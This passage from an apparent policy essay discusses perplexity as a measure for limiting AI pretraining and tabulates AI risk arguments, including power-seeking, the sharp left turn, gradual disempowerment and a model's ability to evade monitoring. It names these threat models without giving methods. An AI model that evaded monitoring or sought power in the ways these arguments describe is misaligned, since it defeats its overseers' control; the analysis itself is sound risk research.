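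The measure can also mislead without any cheating, because it gives heavy weight to confident mistakes. Suppose two models answer questions with two options. One gives its preferred answer a probability of 60% and is right 80% of the time, for an average loss of 0.59. The other gives 99% and is right 85% of the time, but its average loss is worse, at 0.70. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that a more confident model has better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

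The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because models can learn bad behaviour from flawed environments. In Ngo's terms, this shift would move development back toward the task-based route. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures match the risk arguments better than perplexity does, but none measures transfer directly, because an overall index averages known benchmarks and the other two concern particular skills.

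Pachocki himself named four difficulties that Larsen and colleagues list, including advances outside pretraining and an unknown lower bound on perplexity, and he wanted limits to use other measurements as well. Larsen and colleagues support his proposal as a start but consider it incomplete. They also worry that companies would keep inventing better training methods during a pause and then apply them all at once when it ended. That would cause a sudden jump in ability, which is when the sharp left turn would be hardest to handle.

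### The arguments compared

The table shows what each argument requires of AI, and which parts of the argument would still hold if AI had only breadth across known domains or only a single narrow skill.

| Argument | Ability it requires | With breadth alone | With one narrow skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, superintelligence | Transfer far beyond people's | Much weaker, since people could exploit unfamiliar situations | Fails |
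| Soares, sharp left turn | Abilities that transfer further than values | Fails | Fails |
| Carlsmith, power-seeking | Top skill in some domains that bring power, with planning | Holds if those domains and planning are included | Fails without planning |
| Kulveit and colleagues, gradual disempowerment | Breadth across most human work | Holds | Fails |
| Drexler, comprehensive services | Many bounded systems, some of which build new ones | Risks from misuse and lost jobs remain | Only misuse, or AI research, remains a risk |
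| Misuse | Skill in biology or hacking | Holds if the dangerous skill is included | Holds if it is the dangerous one |
| Automated AI research | Skill in AI research | Holds if AI research is included | Holds if AI research is narrow enough to count as one skill |
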